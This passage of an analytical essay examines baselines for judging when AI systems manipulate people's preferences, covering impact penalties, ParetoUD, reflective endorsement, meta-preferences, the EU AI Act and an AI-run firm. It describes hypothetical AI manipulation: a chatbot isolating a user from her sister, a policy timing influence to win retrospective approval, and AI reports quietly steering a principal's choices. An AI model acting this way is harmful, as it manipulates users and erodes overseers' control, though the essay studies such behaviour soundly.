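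With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door. In the simulated futures, opening the door leads to a broken vase, so the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so walking off adds no further penalty. If the baseline instead runs from the beginning, the agent is compared with one that never left the house, where the vase is intact, so closing the door reduces the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the beginning, although that kind of baseline also led the earlier agent to put its vase back on the belt.

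The same can happen with preferences. Suppose a journalist asks an assistant for the most persuasive conspiracy videos it can find. The videos will gradually draw her in, as they did Bob, unless the assistant later shows her some rebuttals. A stepwise penalty penalizes the assistant for this expected change when it plays the videos and gives it no reason to show her the rebuttals afterwards. A penalty that compares her preferences with those she would have had without the assistant does give it a reason to show them.

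No measure of distance can distinguish the journalist's case from Diana's, because in both the system returns a person to her natural course. The cases differ in what the user wanted. Diana's trainer was supposed to make her like exercise, while the journalist only wanted material for an article. A developer therefore has to specify which changes in a person are the purpose of the system and which are by-products, which is easy for a trainer but much harder for a general assistant.

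### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that inaction is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues had already given the example, in a 2018 paper, of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash. A stepwise penalty compares each action with that crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so it would not penalize the agent for spilling the coffee itself. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define in advance for every task.

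Suppose someone has confided in a companion chatbot every night for a year. If it suddenly stopped replying, she might be distraught and withdraw from other people. A penalty that counts only harmful changes relative to not replying would then not apply to a message that made her slightly less willing to see her friends, because silence would have made her withdraw more.

Krakovna and colleagues answer in the 2020 paper that a baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action. If the default outcome is bad, the agent didn't cause it and shouldn't be penalized for it. This answer is convincing when the danger has nothing to do with the agent, as when Alice's friends are drawing her into gambling. It doesn't work for the car or the chatbot, where doing nothing is dangerous only because the system has been acting until now. A baseline that starts before the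 user's first conversation with the chatbot avoids this problem, but it requires guessing how a whole year of her life would have gone without the chatbot.

### What does "without the AI" mean?

A recommender or a chatbot can't do nothing for a year while people keep using it, so researchers need a substitute. Carroll and colleagues list the substitutes used in studies of how much social media algorithms amplify content. The most common is probably a feed in reverse chronological order. Others are a different recommender, no platform at all, and random recommendations.

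The answer can depend on what "without the AI" means. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US elections, in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But when researchers switched people to a chronological feed during the 2020 election, their political attitudes did not change. The different years may explain some of the difference, but the studies also tested different things, since people with a chronological feed still had the platform, their friends' posts and the habit of checking them.

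Even random recommendations can change people's preferences, as they did in Farquhar and colleagues' news simulation. On a real site, they would also reproduce any imbalance in the catalogue. If nine tenths of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, about nine tenths of a random recommender's suggestions will be too. Creators may also have made those videos to suit the site's old algorithm, in which case a baseline of random recommendations still includes some of that algorithm's influence.

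This standard can hide influence as well as exaggerate it. In the earlier example, random slates would have moved Frank's preferences from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). A recommender that deliberately moved them to the same point at the same pace would show no influence by this standard.

Carroll and colleagues still find the inaction policy useful for theory. When inaction is especially hard to define, they recommend being more cautious about influence. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give developers a number to use in a penalty.

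### When everyone else has an assistant

Even if "without the AI" has a clear meaning for Alice, switching off her assistant may remove only part of AI's effect on her preferences. Her friends may all use assistants that influence them, and they in turn influence her. The simulations by Tomašev and colleagues give an idea of how large the remaining effect could be.

In their model, everyone has an assistant, and society's norms keep changing. Users' values, V, move towards the current norms, E, as people learn what works. They also move towards the values of their neighbours and towards the assistant's model of the user, M, which is a running average of the user's past values. Leaving out the neighbours, the changes at each step are

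change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast the user learns and λ is how fast the assistant updates its model. If norms change steadily by *v* per step, users end up behind them by

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Without assistants, α is zero and the lag is v/w. With the simulations' default values (w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), users are 20 steps behind society without assistants and 40 with them. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in this model, increasing a constant pull always makes people fit their society less well. The damage is smaller when the assistant updates faster. Users under a stronger pull also took longer to recover after norms changed suddenly.

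If only Alice gives up her assistant, her neighbours are still 40 steps behind and pull her back with the default social weight of 0.05. The same equations then put her 30 steps behind. The table summarises the three cases.

| Who has an assistant | How far Alice is behind society's norms |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 steps |
| Everyone except Alice | 30 steps |
| Nobody | 20 steps |

Alice's preferences "without the AI" would therefore still include half of the assistants' total effect. An experiment that randomly took assistants away from a few people would have the same problem, because those people would still live among others who had them. To measure the whole effect, researchers would have to randomise entire communities, and even then people would hear from outsiders.

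Norms may also respond to what people value. In an extension of the model, institutions move towards the population's average values at a rate κ, while outside forces such as new technology push norms forward by *v* per step. With κ at 0.05 and the other settings unchanged, norms advance at half the outside pace without assistants and at a third of that pace with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because people and institutions slow each other down.

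With these numbers, the gap between people and their society grows by only a third when everyone gets an assistant, from 10*v* to about 13*v*, whereas it doubled with fixed outside norms. Comparing users with current norms would make the effect look modest and easy to miss, because the norms had slowed down too.

Tomašev and colleagues also find that, even without help from AI, groups with different needs all converge on an average that suits none of them well when social influence is strong compared with individual learning. The assistants' pull does not affect the final outcome, because their models eventually catch up with the users. Under a natural-evolution baseline, this loss of diversity would count as natural. The researchers add that assistants could cause a similar loss if developers gave them a shared set of values to promote.

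The model uses simple rules with the same settings for everyone, so its results illustrate a mechanism and don't predict anything about real people. It also assumes that society is changing for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant holding people to their old values might protect them if, say, society were turning against human rights.

### People who have never been without it

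A child who has had an AI tutor and companion since the age of six has no earlier preferences that are free of AI influence. An initial baseline would only capture preferences that the first systems had already shaped. The natural-evolution baseline still makes sense in theory, but using it would require working out what the child would have preferred after a childhood without AI.

Comparing such children with older people who grew up without AI would not isolate the effect of AI, because generations also differ for other reasons. Kanwal and Tran cite research by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values reflect the conditions of their early lives, such as how secure they felt, so societies change as new generations replace old ones. Comparing children whose families use AI with those whose families refuse it has the same problem, because such families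 probably differ in many other ways.

Taking AI away from these children wouldn't reveal their natural preferences either. Its effects could persist after it was removed, as with the X users who switched to a chronological feed, and some of what researchers observed might be a reaction to losing it. Estimates of natural preferences are most reliable when a system is new, few people use it and everyone remembers life without it. They become less reliable as the system spreads and its influence matters more.

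### A human tutor as the reference

Kanwal and Tran would limit how far a person's preferences under the AI system can differ from what they would be under a reference policy, which doesn't have to be a world without AI. They cap the difference both at each step and in total. Setting both caps to zero comes close to banning influence, and higher caps leave the system some room to be useful.

They use a human tutor as the reference in education, and the only reason they give is that the right comparison depends on the cultural and developmental context. A fuller reason is that if the reference were no teaching at all, a tutor's success would count as excessive influence.

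Suppose a pupil's liking for maths would stay at 3 out of 10 without a tutor and rise to 6 with a good human tutor, and that an AI tutor raises it to 6.5. That result is 3.5 points from the no-tutor standard but only 0.5 from the human-tutor standard. An AI tutor that did nothing would have a gap of 0 by the no-tutor standard and 3 by the human-tutor standard. Using the human tutor as the standard therefore removes the main fault of the no-influence objective, which is that it makes inaction the safe choice.

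This standard doesn't remove offsetting. If the gap stays at 0.5 and the total budget is 10, the AI tutor uses up the budget in 20 weeks. It can then keep within the limit only by reducing the pupil's liking for maths to 6. A stepwise limit would avoid this by counting only each week's new change. It would also limit the speed of change, as Kanwal and Tran intended, but it would let a tutor move a pupil's preferences any distance from the reference, as long as it did so slowly.

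Comparing an AI tutor with a human one sets a standard for how much influence is acceptable. It doesn't estimate what would have happened to pupils without AI, since most would never have had a private tutor. The standard can therefore be used even for children who have never been without AI, because nobody has to work out how they would have grown up without it. But the developer has to choose which human tutor to use as the reference. Some leave their pupils hating maths, and if one of them were the reference, an AI tutor that did the same would meet the standard.

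## Can any standard tell good preference change from manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues' therapy chatbot reinforced the unhealthy habits of thought its user already had. Suppose a developer builds one that challenges such habits instead. Maya, who uses it every week, treats each setback as proof that she is worthless, and she believes this harshness keeps her working hard. She hates the chatbot's challenges at first, but in time she rejects her old way of thinking and wants the chatbot to challenge her more.

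In a second version of the story, the chatbot challenges Maya's habit of discussing her problems with her sister. It tells Maya that her sister holds her back and that it understands her better than her sister does. Maya hates this at first too, but then she comes to agree, stops calling her sister and wants more conversations like these.

Most people would call the first chatbot a good therapist and the second a manipulator, but the numbers from Bob's case fit both. Before the change, Maya scores a week of challenges at −100 and a week without them at 10. Afterward, her scores are 100 and −100. If the chatbot stops, she returns to her old habit.

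### One model, two stories

Carroll and colleagues make this point by comparing Bob with Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise. The models of the two cases have the same actions, scores and rules of change, and differ only in their labels. Suppose the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone. If a single system might start with either person, and its objective depends only on the structure of the model, its best policy treats both people alike, so it is wrong about one of them.

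The same problem affects every baseline. Maya moves equally far from her initial preferences in both versions of her story, and equally far from the preferences she would have had without the chatbot. A limit on total influence, such as Kanwal and Tran's, would allow both changes or forbid both.

One could object that the models are identical only because they leave so much out. A fuller model would record that Maya sleeps better in one version and has lost touch with her sister in the other. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result partly depends on such gaps, but they doubt that developers can include everything relevant or get people to express it as scores. Adding facts also wouldn't be enough by itself, because someone still has to score them, and once the chatbot has turned Maya against her sister, she may count losing touch with her as a gain.

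Carroll and colleagues are also less sure about Diana than about Bob. In their table of best policies, they mark exposing Bob to conspiracy theories as undesirable and nudging Diana as hard to assess, because it might be paternalistic. Their argument shows that scores and rules of change aren't enough to separate the two cases. Other information might be enough, and most proposals differ in what information they add.

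### Would every version of the person agree?

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal adds nothing to the model. It only changes how the scores count. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

Here Θ contains every state of mind that some policy could bring about. EU_θ(π) is policy π's expected total score when we score every step by θ, including steps the person lives through in a different state of mind. Doing nothing always passes this test, so Carroll and colleagues add a second requirement, Pareto efficiency. It rules out a policy if another policy that passes the test scores at least as high under every θ and higher under at least one. They call the combination ParetoUD.

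The table applies the test to Maya. The first two rows use Bob's numbers, and the other three are made up for illustration.

| What the chatbot does each week | Score from Maya before | Score from Maya after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −100 | Passes, but the last three are better for both |
| Challenges her habit | −100 | 100 | Fails, because the earlier Maya prefers nothing |
| Gives general tips | 20 | −90 | Passes, but the last two are better for both |
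| Teaches a sleep routine | 30 | −80 | Passes and is efficient |
| Asks open questions about her week | 25 | −60 | Passes and is efficient |

ParetoUD doesn't choose between the last two, because each version of Maya prefers a different one. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD, but in this table it fails the efficiency requirement. They are probably right, though, that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice. If the chatbot could only challenge Maya or do nothing, ParetoUD would require it to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues get the same result for Bob, Diana and Derek.

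The reason is that the rule rejects any policy Maya would object to in even one of the states of mind in Θ, however slight her objection and however much she would gain as judged from the others. Θ even includes states of mind that only manipulation could produce. If a chatbot can make Maya paranoid, the objections she would have when paranoid can rule out its policies, even if nobody intends to make her paranoid. The rule therefore tends to become stricter as a system becomes better at influencing people. That may be a sensible precaution, but it would rule out much of what a capable therapist does.

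Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no helpful policy passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. This is good advice for a news feed but harder to accept for therapy, because people often need help with the attitudes that make them refuse it.

The rule can also be too permissive, because it applies to a policy as a whole. Suppose the chatbot asks open questions in nine weeks out of ten and challenges Maya in the tenth. The earlier Maya gives this policy an average weekly score of 12.5, and the later Maya gives it −44. Both scores are higher than those for inaction, and no mixture of the policies in the table scores higher with both. In the second version of the story, the rule would therefore allow the chatbot to spend one week in ten turning Maya against her sister, provided that it was useful enough in the other nine.

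Another gap in ParetoUD is that it counts what each version of a person thinks of events, but not what it is like to become a different version. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Charlie drinks too little water, and the policy they list under ParetoUD makes Charlie anxious about dehydration. The policy passes because every version of Charlie would rather drink two units of water than one. The anxiety belongs to the state of mind that does the judging, so it is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels out.

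### Would the person approve afterwards?

A simpler test is to ask Maya at the end. Carroll and colleagues call this the final-reward objective:

U_FR = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1

It applies the "final" standard from Alice's story to every step. The argument for this is that people usually refine their views with experience, so their judgement in retrospect should be the best informed. Someone who has recovered from years of self-blame understands better than before how it harmed her. But Maya approves at the end of both versions, and in the second version her approval is part of the harm.

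A system can even exploit the timing of when a person's preferences are used to judge it. Derek longs to be a poet but dislikes the life once he has it. The best policy under the final-reward objective pushes him into poetry at every step except the last, when it leaves him alone. He then stops living as a poet, his ambition returns, and he looks back with approval on the years that made him miserable.

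Kanwal and Tran include a version of this test, which they call reflective endorsement, among their limits on AI influence. They measure how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, judged by the person's preferences at the end. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would prefer some readily available change to how things went, and a policy is acceptable only if dissatisfaction stays below a set tolerance. They add that a developer could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. This would reveal the problem in Derek's case, because he was unhappy nearly all the time, but not in Maya's, because she stays content without her sister month after month.

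Asking people beforehand as well makes the test harder to cheat. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. Meta could also ask people whether they approve of a change once it has happened. A system can't have shaped an answer that someone gave before first using it, and a change that passes both tests fits what the person wanted beforehand and has their approval afterwards. The second Maya would presumably have said at the start that she wanted to stay close to her sister, so her estrangement fails the first test.

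The double test also blocks some good changes. The first Maya thinks her harshness is useful, so she would have said at the start that she wanted to keep it. In such cases, later regret is more informative than later approval. If Maya comes to regret a change even though the chatbot had months to win her over, her regret counts heavily against the change. If she approves, the chatbot may have helped her or only persuaded her that it did.

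### How did the change come about?

The two chatbots differ most obviously in what they do to Maya along the way. Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* bases a standard on differences of this kind. Ammann asks whether a change in someone's values came about legitimately, separately from whether the new values are good. On this view, AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, so they can't meet the standard simply by keeping everyone as they are.

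Ammann compares people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz, and the cult changes her tastes with psychological pressure and drugs. Since the result is the same, the objection to Elsa's change must be about how it happened. Ammann provisionally proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more easily they can slow, stop or redirect it.

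This separates the two versions of Maya's story better than any measure of distance. In the first, she can argue with the chatbot, ask her sister's opinion of it or quit. In the second, she finds it harder each week to change course because she is losing the person most likely to make her reconsider. A developer could check for this without deciding whether her new opinion of her sister is correct.

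Many real cases fall in between. In Ammann's third example, Finley had no interest in jazz until a recommender system started suggesting videos about it, and is now obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to change either, and the algorithm served the company's interests. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The criterion would also forbid some changes that most people would welcome, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button. Ammann accepts this because giving up on legitimacy seems more dangerous.

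Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on four features. The table shows how they apply to Maya's two chatbots.

| Feature | What it means | Challenging her self-blame | Turning her against her sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person raises the system's reward in training | Yes, if training rewards recovery | Yes, if training rewards time spent chatting |
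| Intent | The system in effect plans how its influence will serve its objective | Probably | Probably |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Low, if it explains its method | High, if it hides its aim |
| Harm | The person would have been better off if the system had not acted | Probably not | Probably |

Any system built to change people has both an incentive and an intent to change them, so neither distinguishes good preference change from manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that software which chooses maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. But if the definition of manipulation leaves out intent, a system that harmed someone once while trying actions at random would count as a manipulator.

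That leaves covertness and harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, if Maya knows what the chatbot is doing, it is persuading her if she agrees to it and coercing her if she doesn't. But Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they are aware of it and know how it works. Their view seems closer to experience, since flattery can work on people who recognise it. Using Maya's loneliness to keep her talking would still be harmful even if the chatbot openly told her it would do this.

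Covertness is also hard to measure. If researchers ask people whether a system tried to influence them, some will say yes because the question suggests it. Developers may not know whether their system influences people covertly, because training can produce strategies that nobody designed or understands.

Judging harm again requires a baseline, because harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that the choice of baseline can conceal a value judgement. If people would have become more polarised without a recommender, using that outcome as the baseline treats the polarisation as acceptable.

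False beliefs are easier to check than harm. Under one of Kanwal and Tran's limits, epistemic integrity, errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences should not be expected to grow. The chatbot would break this rule if it invented a story about Maya's sister gossiping about her. It could also break the rule by saying only true things. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by describing real recent crashes, which leaves the person with an exaggerated idea of the danger. But Kanwal and Tran limit the rule to factual errors, and "your sister holds you back" is largely a judgement, so the chatbot could repeat it every week without stating a checkable falsehood.

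Asking people why they changed their minds is useful but not conclusive. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions of their kidney experiment to describe how they had decided and to rank the patients' features by importance. These accounts didn't always match the preferences a model inferred from the same people's choices. Maya may likewise be wrong when she sincerely says she thought it through for herself.

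### What did the person want to become?

People's wishes about their own preferences are a further source of information. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two kinds. Meta-preferences concern which preferences to have, now or in the future. For example, someone with sexist instincts may wish to be rid of them. Preference-change preferences concern how preferences form. The same person might welcome being argued out of the instincts but object to having them removed by hypnosis.

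Ashton and Franklin sort likes and dislikes by whether the person is glad to have them. A film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't is a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise may also dislike that about themselves. They caution that people don't always want to lose their guilty pleasures, so a system should ask separately which preferences they want to have in the future. It would be bad for a recommender to change people against those wishes or to keep them stuck with preferences they want to outgrow.

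Information of this kind can distinguish two stories that otherwise have the same model. Carroll and colleagues note that their reward functions score events but can't directly score a change from one reward function to another, and they suggest allowing such scores. Suppose now that the earlier Maya does wish she were kinder to herself, unlike in the description so far. She gives 150 points to becoming kinder to herself and −150 to growing apart from her sister. A week of challenges then scores −100 + 150 = 50 if it makes her kinder to herself and −100 − 150 = −250 if it makes her grow apart from her sister, compared with 10 for doing nothing. By her own initial standard, the chatbot should challenge her self-blame but not her relationship with her sister.

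The original Maya is a harder case because she approves of her harshness. According to both her ordinary preferences and her meta-preferences, the chatbot should leave it alone. Her preference-change preferences may be more helpful. She might not want to become gentler with herself but still accept a therapist openly questioning her and giving reasons. The chatbot could then argue with her even though she hasn't consented to the result.

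Franklin and colleagues think people have good reason to accept some methods of changing preferences and reject others. They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to subliminal influence because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't correctly understand. On this account, inducing an addiction is unacceptable, but learning and deliberately working on one's character are fine.

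However, meta-preferences shouldn't always take priority. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a passing wish to like opera doesn't justify a music service playing nothing else. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that it may be wrong to respect some meta-preferences at all. They also point out that platforms have a financial interest in ignoring others, such as a wish to spend less time on them.

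Many philosophers and economists would instead appeal to idealised preferences, the ones a person would have after calm reflection with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues argue that choosing these conditions already expresses meta-preferences, even though the standard sounds more objective than asking Maya what she wants to become. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and they could reasonably reject a standard based on calm reflection.

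Ashton and Franklin propose that before showing an item, a recommender should tell users how it is likely to change their preferences and ask whether they are comfortable with that. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content. But a recommender would also have to predict the item's effect on a particular user, and language models made this kind of prediction poorly in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Ashton and Franklin also suggest that the system show users the preferences it has inferred. If it infers from someone's viewing that they like 1970s musicals, they could confirm this or dismiss it as an anomaly.

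The main loophole is that a system could change the meta-preferences first. If the chatbot persuades Maya that independent people don't lean on their families, she may then fully consent to becoming more distant from her sister. Ashton and Franklin admit this and leave open how easy it would be. They believe meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness can change deeper wishes too.

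If they are right, an initial-preference baseline may work better for meta-preferences than for tastes. Before Maya's first session, a developer could record how she hopes to change and which methods she accepts. A later request that conflicted with this record would need a closer look. The record would go out of date more slowly than a list of her likes, but it could still hold her back because it would include her approval of her own harshness.

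Kanwal and Tran also use the term "meta-preferences", but for limits that a designer sets, and their formulas do not require anyone to ask the person. One limit, inner coherence, restricts how much a system may increase conflict among a person's short-term wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values. In their example, someone works to support a family, but the long hours undermine family life. They would have the person revise the goal to fit the deeper commitment. But measured conflict would also fall if the person cared less about the family. By the same measure, Maya might become more coherent after giving up her sister, since she would no longer feel torn. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits reflect value judgements and are not the only reasonable ones.

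### What developers' rules and EU law require

Developers already have to set rules for how their models may influence people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers both the method of influence and its result. Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning, and it should treat discomfort about disclosing how it is influencing someone as a warning sign. It may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. This implies a baseline of idealised preferences, which nobody can record in advance. A model has to estimate them, and its estimate could be wrong in its own favour. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should also show that it cares about their having other sources of support, which the chatbot that isolated Maya failed to do. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

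In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and subject to human oversight, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of it. This comes closest to judging by current preferences. If Maya asks for help with a message ending contact with her sister, her instruction is clear, but it may result from earlier conversations. The Model Spec also lists honesty and human agency among its values, so her instruction isn't the only consideration.

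EU law uses a different baseline. Franklin and colleagues quote the 2021 draft of Article 5 of the AI Act, which banned subliminal techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The final version, which has applied since February 2025, covers more techniques and adds a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. It bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

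- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition resembles the natural-evolution baseline, but it applies to a decision rather than a preference. It fits slow preference change poorly. By the time Maya stops calling her sister, she may be well informed and doing what she now wants. A regulator would have to trace that decision back to deceptive conversations months earlier and show what she would have done without them.

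The other conditions keep the ban from covering every change a system causes. The first Maya would not have given up her self-blame without her chatbot, but it didn't deceive or harm her. The Act's preamble also says that the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as obtaining explicit consent. A chatbot sold as a wellness app might not qualify for that protection, in which case its developer would have to rely on the ban's conditions.

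Proof may be the biggest obstacle. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss work by the legal scholar Lauren Willis on manipulative advertising. Courts traditionally ask how a reasonable person would have understood a message, but that test works poorly when a system writes a message for one person at a particular time of day. A company may produce so many versions that it can't monitor them all or recover them later. To judge what happened to Maya, a court would need the conversations and some evidence of what she wanted before they began.

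## Do these baselines work for people who direct an AI-run organisation for years?

Maya can stop using her chatbot, and its developer can study thousands of users like her, but someone who directs an AI-run organisation is in a different position. AI systems do most of the organisation's work and make most of its decisions, while a principal (the person or body whose direction they should follow) sets the aims and reviews the results. If the systems also influence what the principal wants, the organisation can drift from its original aims with the principal's full approval.

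Carroll and colleagues designed their estimator for users of a recommender. Nobody appears to have tested it, or any of the other baseline methods, on people who direct an AI-run organisation. The case for extending the methods to them is therefore theoretical, and depends on whether the conditions the methods need still hold.

The nearest evidence comes from experiments on advice. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price and then consult either ChatGPT or their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. But this was a change of belief about one share price. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that participants rated AI advisers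 as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made much the same donations whether they had talked to an AI adviser, a human or nobody.

Suppose Ruth founds an AI-run firm that makes medical tests. She wants it to sell malaria tests to poor regions at cost, and to make other tests only to pay for this. AI systems run the laboratories, factories and sales. Every quarter they send her a report with a few options for the next one, so she reviews the firm 40 times in ten years.

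### What the methods need

Carroll and colleagues trained their estimator on thousands of simulated users. Ruth provides one record of 40 choices. The company that supplies her AI systems could pool the records of many founders, but those founders run different businesses for different reasons, so an estimator trained on their records would describe an average founder.

With many people, researchers can observe much of the baseline directly. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 participants first said which way they were leaning on a decision. They were then randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none before deciding. This design supplies both an initial and a natural-evolution baseline. A developer could run a similar trial on managers before selling a reporting system. Ruth would learn from it whether the system tends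 to sway managers, but not whether it has swayed her.

The estimator also needs records from varied systems. Ruth could create some variety by letting chance decide which of two reporting systems prepares each report. Suppose outside events change the weight she would give to malaria tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a random amount each quarter with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 20 reviews with each system, she would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if it was at least about

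2.8 × 0.05 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.044 per review

If one system moved her by 0.02 per review and the other didn't move her at all, she would probably miss the difference, although the first system would have moved her by 0.4 over 20 reviews. The calculation also assumes that one quarter's report doesn't affect how she reads the next.

The available evidence covers much less than ten years. The simulated users made ten choices each, and the longest controlled experiment on real people lasted eight weeks. A program that simulated Ruth's next 40 reviews would treat each simulated choice as part of her record, so its errors could build up. A developer also can't avoid slow influence by rewarding the firm's systems only for the coming quarter, because the firm has to plan factories years ahead. MONA relies on an overseer's forecasts instead, but if Ruth is the overseer, she will base her forecasts on the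 systems' own reports.

Some slow changes would not show up in Ruth's preferences, because she could still want exactly what she wanted at the start but have much less power to get it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people might hand over one decision after another for good reasons, which together could weaken their ability to challenge decisions and revise objectives. Ruth might hand over purchasing in year two, the choice of outside experts in year four and the agenda for her own reviews in year six.

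"Without the AI" has no clear meaning here either. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a substitute, but random reports would be useless to Ruth and might ruin the firm. If the AI systems had done nothing, there would have been no firm and no results for her to learn from. She could ask how a firm with human managers would have influenced her, but like the comparison with a human tutor, this would only give her a standard for acceptable influence. That standard isn't very demanding, since human managers also flatter their superiors and hide bad news.

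### Who controls what the principal sees

Ruth gets nearly all her information about her firm from the firm itself, whereas a recommender's user can close the app and look elsewhere. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still approve every decision.

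Ruth's choices may then reveal very little about what she wants, and the firm could abandon its founding aim without her ever changing her mind. Suppose each report offers three options, which cut the weight the firm gives to malaria tests by 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06, and she always picks the smallest cut. Someone who looked only at her approvals would see 40 decisions to shrink the programme. An estimator that also had the rejected options could infer that she prefers small cuts to large ones, but not whether she would have preferred no cut, because no report offered that option.

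Professionals interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) often put their own expertise first, and one called AI recommendations "just another piece of information". That is reassuring for a doctor, who can also examine the patient, but Ruth's other information comes from the same AI systems. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) adds that a principal deceived by AI agents may be unable to monitor them reliably or give them useful feedback.

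The priorities that a company gives a model in training can also slant its reports, even without any plan to influence Ruth. Park asked two versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions. The version without instruction and alignment training put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. The trained version put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. If Ruth's reports came from the trained version, she might take its emphasis on customers as a neutral reading of the facts.

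Park also tested whether models would reverse a recommendation under pressure from shareholders, rivals or a financial crisis. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 1 of 60 cases and GPT-5 mini in 15 of 60. Both are small models, and their developers have since released better ones. The models also mostly stuck to options we might want them to keep, such as halting food production when contamination was rising but still legal. Such rigidity might even protect Ruth's malaria programme in a bad year. But the protection would depend on how a supplier trained the model, which she can't inspect or renegotiate, and it might disappear with the next model.

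Even a perfect record of Ruth's early wishes would leave many later decisions open. It might not cover whether to sell patients' data to insurers, or whether to develop a kind of test that didn't exist when she founded the firm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. It suggests giving AI agents a duty of loyalty and training them to be uncertain about their principal's goals, so that they ask the principal. Asking is better than guessing, but the answers come from Ruth as she is now, and the system chooses when to ask and how to phrase the question.

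### Forty small changes

Suppose the firm starts by giving malaria tests a weight of 0.9 and profit from other tests a weight of 0.1. To prevent sudden changes, Ruth adopts a stepwise limit, under which the weight on malaria tests may move by at most 0.02 per review. If every review uses the full allowance in the same direction, the total change is

40 × 0.02 = 0.8

After 40 changes of 0.02 each, the weight has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, and the firm has never broken the rule. If each change had gone up or down at random, the net change would typically have been about 0.02 × √40, or 0.13. A change of 0.8 therefore points to a steady push in one direction, but the numbers don't identify its source.

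Ruth could measure the change from year zero instead and allow a total of 0.2. The decline would then stop after ten reviews, or two and a half years. Whether that is a good thing depends on why the weight was falling. Consider two possible histories of the firm:

- The reports describe the malaria programme's costs in ever more detail and mention its patients less and less. Ruth gradually loses interest in it.
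- Governments start giving away better malaria tests, one region after another. Ruth gradually moves the money to a disease for which poor regions still have no test.

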